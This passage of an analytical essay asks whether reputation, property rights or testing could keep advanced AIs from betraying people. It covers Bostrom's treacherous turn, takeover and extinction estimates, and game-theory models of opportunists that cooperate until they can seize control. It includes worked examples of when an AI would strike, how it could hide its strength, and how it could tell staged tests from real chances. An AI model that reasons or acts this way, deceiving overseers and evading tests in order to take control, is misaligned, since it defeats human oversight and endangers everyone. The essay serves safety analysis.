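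Assadi thinks mind-reading of this kind will be difficult because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also argues that people, unlike hens, which were never part of our property system, would hold land and shares under the same laws as AIs. Amazon doesn't take the stall of someone selling ice cream on a beach, even if the seller understands nothing about its corporate structure.

That is a good reason to think the law would protect people at first, but the hen example still shows that a reputation can be narrow. Other AIs would learn something from a theft only if they thought the thief might treat them the same way. Filan noted that people who expect AIs to overtake us could stop eating animals to set a better example. He had the impression that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most still eat meat. Assadi wondered whether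 he should become vegetarian again.

### Tasmania and other conquests

Assadi argues that conquerors have taken everything less often than people suppose. British rulers let some Indian princes keep their lands. After the Mongols conquered China, he says, they planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. This fits Olson's argument that a ruler who stays in one place gains more by taxing people than by plundering them.

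Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest exception. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. In the nineteenth century, British colonists killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and exiled the survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Assadi says the gap in capability was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He therefore thinks people would be safer if AIs improved gradually and joined the existing system early.

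He also says the colonists had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, which is doubtful. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, working for the colonial government, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender, and they were then exiled. The Tasmanians could negotiate, but they had no way to make the colonists treat them well afterwards.

The Cherokees are a more awkward case for Assadi, because they did have treaties with the United States. They had also adopted modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational, since it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American offers and made later wars worse. He may be right, but the loss of trust didn't stop the United States from taking the land or from expanding further.

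Filan worried that one such breach could start a chain reaction, even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of taking something from people. With 200 AIs acting independently, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that quickly outgrows everyone else. His argument gives such an AI no reason to hold back, because it would need no partners.

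### How little it might cost to spare people

Even an AI with no use for people or their property system might spare them if it would lose little by doing so. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and in sunlight, and because people might otherwise build a rival superintelligence.

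The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the post should have addressed how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought the main drawback of keeping Earth habitable would be a delay in the AI's expansion, closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things, including protecting the environment. On this view, an AI that cared about people even slightly might let them live.

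Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts that Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, about one part in 2.2 billion, but doubts that an AI would leave it to us for that reason. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't give you that just because he can afford it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that almost anyone could keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, but hardly anyone does. Even if sparing people took very little, an AI would still need a reason to do it.

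Reputation could give a much stronger AI a reason to spare people. Suppose sparing them would take a billionth of the AI's resources, and some powerful future partner would refuse deals worth 1% of those resources if it learned that the AI had killed everyone. The AI would do better to spare people if it thought the chance of meeting such a partner was more than one in ten million.

The same reasoning could also give an AI a reason not to spare people. If leaving them unsupervised gave them a one in a million chance of building a rival able to take everything from the AI, the AI's expected loss would be a thousand times the resources needed to spare them. Christiano thought an advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that accepted all these estimates would keep people alive and watch them closely.

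A weak reason for restraint wouldn't be enough in some situations. Christiano thought that AIs fighting each other might grab resources from people to gain a few days' advantage, and that a weaker AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month. The notes put the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of all people. These numbers are guesses, and the notes are, in their own words, "pretty low-effort".

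### Alive, with property, or in control

An AI could keep people alive but leave them little else. In Redwood Research's estimates, survivors might live in shelters after industry has destroyed the biosphere, or exist only as uploads (digital copies of their minds). Keeping only uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving Earth would take more, but probably less than a billionth.

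Thompson's taxed miners keep only enough to keep them working, so the AI has already seized what it wants and is merely limiting how much it takes. Leaving people their property, which Assadi's argument is meant to protect, would require more of the AI, especially early on, when people would own most of the land and companies.

Property wouldn't necessarily give people control either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions, and predict that its human residents would soon hold nearly all the power. The human owners Assadi describes would similarly depend on AIs to respect and enforce their claims.

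An AI would probably be less willing to leave people control than anything else. People with control could shut the AI down, retrain it or build a competitor, which could stop it from getting anything it wanted.

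## The treacherous turn: building trust in order to spend it

An AI that wants control but can't yet take it benefits from the trust of people who could shut it down or retrain it. It might therefore behave well only because it is weak, and observers might mistake this for good character.

### Why a good record might prove little

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story about how this could happen. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgment, so engineers build smarter AIs, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. It behaves better as they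 make it smarter, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

The people in this story have real evidence, but they extend a trend past the point where the AI's incentives change. Bostrom named this change the treacherous turn. More intelligence helps a weak AI work out what its overseers want to see, but it also helps the AI defeat them once it is strong enough.

The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why an AI would no longer need to seem friendly once it became strong. It could take by force what it used to trade for, and it could resist being shut down or changed. It might gain these abilities at different times. An AI that could hide copies of itself where its operators couldn't delete them, but couldn't run a power station, would be safe from shutdown but still want to trade.

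Bostrom warns that playing nice to survive is not the only form a treacherous turn could take. An AI might not mind being terminated if it expected its makers to give its successor similar goals. It could then deliberately malfunction in a way that made the engineers who examined it think they had learned something and trust the next system more.

Another of his examples involves no deception at first. An AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor could still stop it, the AI hides the idea until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong before the AI had the idea.

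### A last round that only one side can see

Yudkowsky and Soares's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, applies similar reasoning to an explicit bargain in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence. In return, the AI promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the promise, because it probably won't value promises for their own sake and nobody will be able to punish it.

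People often keep their word even to someone who can do nothing more for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gave us a general distaste for cheating because that was easier to evolve than an instinct to cheat only when our reputation was safe. They doubt that AI training will produce the same distaste. They accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep some deals, but they expect that a superintelligence would not. A promise made by its younger self might not bind it anyway.

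An AI without honour has only its reputation to protect, and reputation stops mattering in the last round, as it does in the trust game. The usual answer is that nobody in real life knows which round is the last. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that sometimes it is obvious, as when one party becomes so powerful that the others can no longer realistically retaliate.

This kind of last round has no date that both sides know in advance. The AI creates it by becoming strong enough, and may be the only one to notice. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a game theory paper, shows that cooperation becomes possible with even a very small departure from common knowledge of how many rounds there will be. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) This helps explain why people and an AI might cooperate for years while suspecting that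 it will end badly. But it offers limited reassurance, because it gives the AI no reason to continue once it knows that people can no longer respond.

### Broken treaties and the East India Company

Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are colonial. Europeans in North America made treaties with Native American tribes, then broke some of them when they wanted the land and the tribes could no longer resist.

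The history of the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, fits this pattern closely. In 1868, after a war in which the Lakota forced the US Army to abandon its forts on the Bozeman Trail, the United States signed a treaty reserving the hills for them. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. The Lakota could still win battles, as they did against Custer at Little Bighorn in 1876, but many now depended on government rations. Congress cut off the rations until they gave up the hills, and took the land in 1877.

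But a century later, in 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Lakota, who have refused the money because they want the land. That ruling was possible only because the United States had courts that could rule against it. An AI that controlled everything would face such a court only if it chose to keep one.

The other example is Bengal, where, as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, the East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become its nawab, or ruler. Soon afterwards the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself. That is broadly right, but the Company did keep its original promise by putting Mir Jafar on the throne after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. It replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, then fell out with Mir Qasim and brought Mir Jafar back in 1763. Two years later it obtained the right to collect Bengal's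 taxes.

The Company therefore turned on its partners in stages, while it still needed a local ruler. Mir Jafar dealt with the Company again after it betrayed him, probably because he had no better way back to power. Other rulers also kept signing agreements with it, and some of those agreements lasted. The Nizam of Hyderabad allied with the Company in 1798, and his successors kept their throne until independent India took over the state in 1948.

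Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that colonisers mostly kept some of their deals, that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously, and that the European powers didn't have a spotless reputation to lose. The betrayals are good evidence that the risk of losing trust often fails to restrain a stronger party, but poor evidence of how often, since Yudkowsky and Soares chose them to illustrate betrayal.

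### Enemies who behave like friends

Economists described this pattern long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives, judging only by that person's actions. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from choosing to "cash in". Salonen and Wiberg (1987) explain in *Reputation Pays* that even an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, because doing so increases his future opportunities.

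When a deceptive adviser chooses to lie depends on the stakes. Suppose he can mislead an investor only once, because the investor will never listen to him again. A lie would gain him 5 this year or 50 next year, when the investor has a bigger decision to make. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, next year's lie is worth 47.5 today, so he tells the truth this year. An investor who tests advisers on small decisions before trusting them with a large one would therefore learn nothing about him.

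Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) show in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that such imitation can last for almost the whole game, even when both sides know exactly when it will end. Each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. If both are known to be self-interested, they reason backward from the last round and defect in every round.

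Now suppose one player, the truster, thinks there is a small probability t that the other always plays tit-for-tat. A self-interested partner has a reason to imitate that strategy, since the first time it defects against a cooperating truster it reveals what it is. Both then defect for the rest of the game and get nothing more. With n rounds left, defecting is worth at most a. Kreps and colleagues prove that cooperating is worth at least b in the current round and t(n − 2) + 3b − a in the rounds after it. The opportunist therefore keeps cooperating with a cooperative truster as long as

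n > (2a − 4b + 2t) / t.

If a is 1.5, b is −1 and t is 10%, the right-hand side is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the opportunist would imitate tit-for-tat for more than 900 of them. The limit would still be 72 in a game of 10,000 rounds, and Kreps and colleagues note that it is loose, so the opportunist might wait even longer. The truster learns nothing from the long stretch of cooperation, and still thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat. The researchers watching the AI in Bostrom's sandbox likewise learn little from its good behavior.

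This can work without fooling anyone. The truster may know that the partner is an opportunist, as long as the partner isn't sure that the truster knows. The partner then keeps up the act, and the truster pretends to believe it, because both do better that way. People might similarly keep using an AI they distrusted as long as it was useful and the end of the cooperation seemed far away. Andreoni and Miller tested this theory experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

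### What the truster gets in the meantime

Being deceived in this way can even leave the deceived party better off. In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, a board fills a post, such as chair of a trade union club, for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 per term. A more able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its preferences, so for a single term it would choose the safe candidate.

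With five terms, the board can do better by hiring the able candidate. Even if he disagrees with it, he follows its policy for three terms to protect his reputation. In the fourth he betrays it half the time, and in the fifth he betrays it if he still has the job. The board can expect about 4.2 in total, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

The board can accept the risk of hiring the able candidate because a betrayal makes only one term worthless. If the betrayal took everything the board owned, three good terms wouldn't make up for it. Similarly, an AI that eventually cheats on an invoice may well be worth employing, but one that eventually takes control could do far more damage than its years of good service were worth.

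Concern for reputation also makes it harder to tell good partners from bad ones. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, distinguishes a discipline effect, in which this concern makes a biased adviser give less biased advice, from a sorting effect, in which listeners learn who is biased. Listeners learn less about who is biased as biased advisers behave better. *Good Lies*, another paper on biased advisers, points out that an early lie at least shows the listener whom to replace.

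Morris also finds that a good adviser may withhold honest advice because a biased adviser would say the same thing. A trustworthy AI that needed more access to hospital records to treat patients properly might not ask for it, because an AI planning to seize control would ask too. Patients would then get worse treatment, and people still wouldn't learn whether the AI was trustworthy.

An opportunist can betray trust repeatedly instead of making a single irreversible turn. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes one possible policy: tell the truth until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceive until it falls below a lower one, and then start rebuilding it. An AI selling inflated medical claims might repeat this cycle many times, whereas one that expected to win outright wouldn't need to plan for rebuilding trust.

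An AI might have to hide its strength as well as its goals. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy whom everyone knows to be an enemy but who may have a secret source of intelligence. The spy passes up chances to use it so that the target will think the spy is ignorant and become less careful. People who suspected an AI's motives might still relax if they thought it was too weak to act on them.

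### How long an AI would wait

An example shows how long an AI could cooperate before trying to seize power. Cooperation is worth 10 a year to the AI, a successful seizure is worth 1,000, and a failed one is worth 0. The chance of success is 5% in the first year and rises by 5 percentage points each year until it reaches 95%. The discount factor is 0.95.

Cooperating forever is worth 200, so an AI that had to strike now or never would strike once its chance of success passed the 20% threshold calculated earlier. But this AI can wait. In the first year, striking is worth 50, while cooperating for a year and then striking is worth 10 + 0.95 × 100, or 105. At a 90% chance of success, striking is worth 900 and waiting another year is worth 912.5. Striking becomes the better choice only at 95%, when the AI has nothing more to gain by waiting.

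The AI therefore looks reliable for 18 years and attacks in the nineteenth. At the start, this plan is worth about 498, far more than either striking at once or cooperating forever. Changing only the AI's patience gives very different results:

| δ | Chance of success when it strikes | Years of good behaviour first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 3 |
| 0.93 | 85% | 16 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 18 |
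| 0.99 | never strikes | no end |

Patience can keep an AI from ever attacking, or it can make the AI wait for a better chance to attack. An impatient AI attacks early and usually fails. A more patient one is more dangerous, because it waits until it will almost certainly win. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI never attacks, because cooperating forever is worth 1,000 and the best attack is worth only 950.

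The safe result in the last row depends on the prize staying at 1,000 however patient the AI is. That makes sense if the AI seizes a single stockpile. If control instead brings a steady income, the prize is worth more to a more patient AI. An income of 50 a year is worth 1,000 at a δ of 0.95, but 5,000 at 0.99. With a 95% chance of getting that income, the AI would again wait 18 years and then attack. Patience would then restrain it only if willing partners provided more each year than it could expect to get by ruling.

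### What might make it act too soon

The AI can wait 18 years only if people leave it in place that long. If there is a 10% risk each year that they will replace it, after which it gains nothing, the effective δ falls to 0.855. The AI then strikes once its chance of success passes about 36%. Because that chance rises in steps, it first passes the threshold at 40%, after seven years.

An AI in this position would have a 52% chance of being replaced before it attacked, a 29% chance of attacking and failing, and a 19% chance of taking control. Without the risk of replacement, it would have a 95% chance of taking control. In this case, a greater risk of replacement makes people much safer, although it makes the AI attack sooner and with a lower chance of success. A failed attack could also warn people about other AIs built in the same way.

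Whether an AI that expects to be replaced has reason to hurry depends on what replaces it. If the chance of success rises because AI in general is improving, and not because one system has had years to prepare, a replacement with the same goals would start at the higher chance and might strike at once. Bostrom's AI, which doesn't mind being terminated because its successor will share its goals, then has no more reason to hurry than an AI that will never be replaced.

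An AI might also act early because it misjudges its chances. Some AIs will be overconfident, and if many are waiting, the first to attack will probably be one that has badly overestimated its strength. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make an AI act early, since one that thought its chance was equally likely to be 20% or 60% could treat it as 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a player in a repeated game may try a quick defection early to see whether the other side retaliates. An AI could test its overseers in the same way with a small theft. They would learn a lot from catching it while losing little, but the AI would find out that nobody was checking if they missed it.

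A clumsy AI might give itself away without attacking. According to a LessWrong entry, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. But this outcome is less likely, according to the entry, if many tasks reward an AI for being more capable while few reward it for having exactly human goals.

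Even an AI that strikes too soon may succeed. In the example with replacement, the first attack has a 40% chance of success, so the first clear sign of treachery could be the takeover itself.

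## Whether deception can build trust that lasts

The treacherous-turn argument assumes an AI can earn trust it doesn't deserve and keep it until it is strong enough to seize power. If people would catch the deception before then, only a trustworthy AI could count on lasting trust, and an AI that valued trust would have a reason to be trustworthy. The two sides first disagree about whether people would catch it in time, which depends on how much they can learn about an AI by watching it behave well.

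### What a good record teaches

Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy, meaning that it keeps faith whatever it could gain, or an opportunist, which keeps faith only while that pays. They expect an opportunist to behave well in 90% of rounds, and they then see ten good rounds. A trustworthy AI was certain to produce that record, while an opportunist had a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of producing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that the AI is trustworthy at

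(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.74.

After fifty good rounds the chance is above 99%.

But an opportunist waiting for a bigger prize would behave well in every round. The 0.35 then becomes 1, and the answer goes back to 0.5 and stays there even after ten million rounds. A record is informative only if it includes occasions when an opportunist would probably have cheated. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same ten years of good service. Someone who expects opportunists to slip up will be almost certain that the AI is trustworthy, while someone who expects them to be patient will have learned nothing.

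### A reputation for keeping promises

An AI that does many different jobs can become known for doing what it said it would, even though it can't easily become known for one particular action. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) model a firm that announces its plans before each customer decides whether to trust it. An honest firm always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm can do something else. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word.

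In their example, selling high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when its costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. If costs are low three-quarters of the time, a firm that always delivers high quality averages 0.5. An honest firm that warns customers off when costs are high earns nothing in those rounds but averages 0.75 overall.

Customers may not believe a promise of high quality, though. If they think opportunists are more likely to make that promise, it looks suspicious. Even an honest firm then promises only low quality, nobody buys, and customers never find out that they were wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm can avoid this outcome if customers know that it sometimes can't choose its quality. A contractor who is ill can't do good work, and a firm facing an inspection can't risk doing bad work. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high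 quality because it can't deliver anything else, so the promise no longer marks a firm as an opportunist. Each time customers doubt the firm and it keeps its word, its reputation improves, so the doubts can't last long. If each restriction applies 1% of the time, a very patient firm can count on an average payoff of at least about 0.725.

This guarantee covers opportunists too, because they can copy the honest firm. A patient AI could therefore profit from keeping its word whatever its motives, which supports the case for restraint. But in this example, a broken promise never earns the firm more than 2, and later customers always hear about it. An opportunist that could eventually gain thousands by breaking a promise would keep its promises only until that chance came.

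Whoever breaks a promise can lose a lot when the victims have somewhere else to go. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of First Boston, an investment bank that in the early 1990s paid smaller bonuses than it had promised and lost many of its senior staff to Merrill Lynch.

### How a false reputation wears away

People usually see an AI's conduct less clearly than those customers do. A bad medical recommendation may be sabotage or an honest mistake, and a patient may recover in spite of it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that this uncertainty hurts a deceiver in the long run. If partners see only noisy evidence of a player's conduct, and the player's type never changes, they will almost surely recognize an opportunist eventually.

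To see why, suppose an opportunist always behaved exactly as a trustworthy player would. Both types would produce bad results equally often, so its partners would have no reason to trust it less after one. The opportunist could then cheat now and then without hurting its reputation, so it would. Each small lapse is almost invisible, but over enough rounds the bad results become too frequent to have come from a trustworthy player. When partners see everything, by contrast, a single lapse exposes the opportunist, so it has a strong reason never to lapse, and its false reputation can last forever.

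The theorem doesn't specify how long discovery takes. Suppose honest work turns out well 95% of the time and cheating 80%. Suppose also that people start out thinking the AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or an opportunist, and know how often an opportunist would cheat. The table shows roughly how long they would need to become 99% sure the AI was an opportunist.

| Share of rounds in which it cheats | Rounds needed |
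|---|---|
| 50% | 110 |
| 5% | 8,100 |
| 1% | 196,000 |

If somebody checked all the answers, an AI that answers a million questions a day would get through 196,000 rounds in about five hours. An AI that gives a government one important piece of advice a week would need more than 150 years to get through 8,100 rounds.

Late discovery may not hurt the opportunist much either. In Cripps and colleagues' example, a trusted player earns 2 per round by behaving well and 3 by cheating. With the same 95% and 80% chances, a patient player whom everyone knows to be an opportunist can average at most about 1.67. If partners think it might be trustworthy, a sufficiently patient opportunist can average almost 2, counted from the start of the game, because it makes most of its gains before they find out what it is.

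The theorem also doesn't apply to one kind of opportunist. Cripps and colleagues assume that the player would gain by cheating in an ordinary round. An AI that wanted only control might have nothing to gain from padding an invoice or giving a patient the wrong drug. It would then behave just like a trustworthy AI in every ordinary round, without effort, and there would be no excess of bad results to notice. This may be the most serious problem with the hope that time will expose a deceiver.

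### Starting small

People can also try to make an opportunist reveal itself while little is at stake, by trusting it with small things first and larger ones only after it has behaved well. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who jointly choose the stakes of their relationship and can betray each other at any time. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, shows that two good partners can build up cooperation by starting small, no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

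The stakes have to rise slowly, because an opportunist who expects a jump will wait for it. In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) works out how fast they can rise for a truster, Alice, and an untrustworthy partner, Bob. At full stakes, Bob gains B by mistreating Alice and loses 1 each time he treats her well. He would rather mistreat her now than next round if the stakes rise by a factor of less than (B + 1)/(δB). With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a B of 10, Alice can raise them by up to 22% a round.

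Bob dislikes behaving well, which gives him a reason to hurry. An AI that earns something from honest work can wait longer, so people have to raise the stakes more slowly. In the repeated trust game, cooperation earned the AI 10 and a grab earned it 100, and an AI with a δ of 0.85 would grab. Suppose people start at 1% of those stakes. A grab is then worth 1, while waiting a round is worth 0.1 plus 0.85 times the value of a grab in the next round. The AI grabs at once only if the stakes will rise by less than about 5.9%.

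If people raise the stakes by 5% a round, they lose very little to an opportunistic AI, but they need 95 rounds to reach full stakes with a trustworthy one. If they double the stakes each round, they reach full stakes in seven rounds, but they do so with the opportunistic AI as well.

Keeping to a slow schedule is hard. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, describe a plan under which every bad partner would cheat in the first round. Anyone who passes that round must be good, so the truster wants to move straight to full stakes. But a bad partner who foresees this will behave well in the first round. A company whose AI has done well in the first month of a two-year trial would be similarly tempted to skip the rest, especially if its competitors weren't waiting.

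Starting small works in the laboratory. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed total stake divided between the two games. Pairs earned most when about a third of the stake was in the first game. When players could choose the division themselves, the share who preferred to start small rose from 36% in the early rounds to 54% in the last ones. Andreoni and colleagues also explain that if the second game is too large, early cooperation is no longer a useful signal, because even people who mean to defect later will cooperate at first.

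In that experiment, the best second stake was about twice the first. For an AI, control over everything could be worth far more than twice the prize in its largest test. Suppose the largest test prize is worth 100 to the AI and control is worth 100,000. With a δ of 0.95, the AI would pass up the smaller prize even if it had to wait 134 rounds for its chance at control and earned nothing in between. With a δ of 0.99, it would wait 687 rounds.

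Intermediate tests would help, but an AI may not gain control gradually. An AI that can disable half of the systems able to stop it may be close to being able to disable the rest. Alice also decides how much Bob can take from her, whereas an AI's opportunities grow with its abilities, even if no one has decided to trust it more.

### Sellers who cashed in

Online sellers show how much a reputation can matter to whoever has it. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers and found that weekly sales growth fell from +5% to −8% when a seller received a first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived faster and did much less damage.

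These sellers seem to have lost sales because of the rating itself, not because they had begun to neglect their customers. A working-paper version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), examines 41 cases in which a buyer left a glowing comment but clicked "negative" by mistake. Sales growth fell even more sharply in those cases.

The sellers' behaviour seems to have changed too. They made 241 sales on average before the first complaint, but only 189 more before the second. Cabral and Hortaçsu found no sign that buyers had become harsher, and concluded that sellers made less effort once they lost their perfect record. If an AI responded the same way, people who stopped trusting it altogether after one mistake would give it less reason to behave well.

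Some sellers also exploited their reputations before leaving eBay. Among those who left, 4.4% of the last 25 ratings were negative or neutral, compared with 1.6% over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings had received only 54 bad ones before her last 25 sales, which brought 11 more. But the average was only about one bad rating in the last 25 sales, so most sellers probably left without cheating many people, and some may have left because business was already going badly.

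Operators of dark-web markets had much more to gain by leaving. These sites sell mostly illegal goods, and many hold their users' money until the goods arrive. In an exit scam, the operators attract loyal customers, then close the site without warning and keep the money. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 31 markets that operated between 2011 and 2019. Of the 24 that closed, 12 ended in exit scams, 9 in police raids and 3 in voluntary closures. *Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023) lists 10 exit scams, 6 voluntary closures and 5 police takedowns among 21 major markets that closed from 2019 to 2022. When operators closed a market themselves, they took the money in 12 of 15 cases in the first sample and 10 of 16 in the second.

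| Market | Estimated sum taken |
|---|---|
| Sheep Marketplace | $100 million |
| Evolution | $34 million |
| Empire Market | $30 million |
| Wall Street Market | $11 million |

The figure for Evolution comes from *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a study of reputation on these markets. Evolution was the largest market of its time, and users knew it for its stability and professionalism. The figure for Wall Street Market comes from the US Justice Department, as reported in Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals*. It refers to an attempted scam that helped police catch the operators.

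The administrators of Aurora Market told an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with three to five million after about five months. According to Wang and colleagues, the administrators carried out their own exit scam about three months later. White House Market's operators instead announced that they had reached their goal, stopped taking new orders and let sellers complete existing ones. Before the two markets closed, a customer would have had trouble telling the two kinds of operator apart.

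These cases fit the treacherous-turn argument well, since a good reputation brought in the money that made betrayal worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that markets were most likely to close when they were most visible or growing fast. But the operators were anonymous criminals who could start again under another name, and no court would help their victims. The victims could also switch to other markets. ElBahrawy and colleagues estimate that within five days of a closure, 85% of the regular users they would have expected to see were trading elsewhere. People who had lost control of their governments and power stations to an AI would have no alternative to switch to.

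### A partner that people can test

An eBay buyer learns about a seller only from real sales, but an AI's developers can stage thousands of situations in which it appears able to cheat, including a chance to take control of everything. Building trust from small stakes normally leaves the largest stake untested, because testing it means risking it. If the AI believes the staged chance is real, people can test how it acts at that stake without the risk.

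Whether this works depends on how well the AI can recognise a test. The AI in the earlier example valued cooperation at 200, a successful seizure at 1,000 and a failed one at 0, so it needed at least a 20% chance of success to try. Suppose 99 of every 100 chances it sees are tests, and an attempt on the real one would certainly succeed. If it can't tell them apart, an attempt is worth only 10 on average, so it never tries. People are then safe from it, but they learn nothing about its motives, because a trustworthy AI would pass every test too.

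Suppose real chances look real to the AI 90% of the time, while tests look real 1% of the time. When a chance looks real, there is a 48% probability that it is, so the AI strikes. It will also strike in about one test in a hundred, so 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. If only one test in 10,000 looks real to the AI, 300 tests have a 3% chance of catching it. If it passes them all, people who began by thinking it 50% likely to be trustworthy should then think it about 51% likely.

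The model of Cripps and colleagues implies a drawback to perfect checking. An opportunist that knew people saw everything it did might never lapse, and they could then learn nothing from its good behaviour about what it would do unwatched. In the model, if any noise remained in what people saw, small lapses would still expose it eventually.

Developers also retrain and replace their AIs, whereas Cripps and colleagues assume a player whose type never changes. They suggest that reputations can have lasting effects if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about types, and each new version of an AI could do that. People who had spent 8,100 rounds discovering one version's true motives would have to start again with the next, unless they knew that retraining had not changed them.

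## Whether force can restore trust or replace it

An AI that has openly seized control gains nothing more by pretending to be trustworthy, because people now know what it does when it gets the chance. How much it has lost depends on how soon they would trust it again, and on whether it could use fear, surveillance or persuasion to get what their trust had given it.

### How trust returns after a confiscation

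*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models households that decide each round whether to produce, and a government that then either collects a fixed tax or confiscates all the output. A trustworthy government can only tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. Households can't tell which type they have, and the type occasionally changes without anyone noticing.

Suppose a household can spend 4 to produce something worth 10, and the tax is 20%. It gains 4 if the government taxes and loses 4 if the government confiscates, so it produces only if the chance of confiscation is no more than 50%. The government has a 2% chance of changing type each round, in either direction, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Phelan's equations then give these results:

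| Quiet rounds since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 24% | 51% |
| 1 | 6% | 46% | 53% |
| 2 | 13% | 66% | 58% |
| 3 | 27% | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 100% |

Right after a confiscation, people know that the government was an opportunist, and there is only a 2% chance that it has changed without their seeing it. Trust can't return all at once. If households expected every opportunist to confiscate again immediately, one round without a confiscation would convince them that the government was trustworthy. An opportunist could then gain an excellent reputation by giving up very little, since hardly anyone was producing. But if households were sure that an opportunist would hold back, they would all produce, and it could take everything without making its position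 any worse. So an opportunist sometimes confiscates and sometimes doesn't, and each round without a confiscation is only weak evidence that the government is trustworthy.

An opportunist will pass up one haul only if it expects a bigger one later, so the share of households producing has to keep rising. Once every household is producing, the haul can't grow, so the opportunist takes everything. Few opportunists wait that long, and in this example only about 3% go four rounds without seizing anything.

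If nothing replaces the opportunist, about 39% of households produce in an average round, and it takes about 2.6 per household. A trustworthy government would collect 2 with everyone producing. Repeated betrayal therefore shrinks the economy by about 60% but still leaves the opportunist with more.

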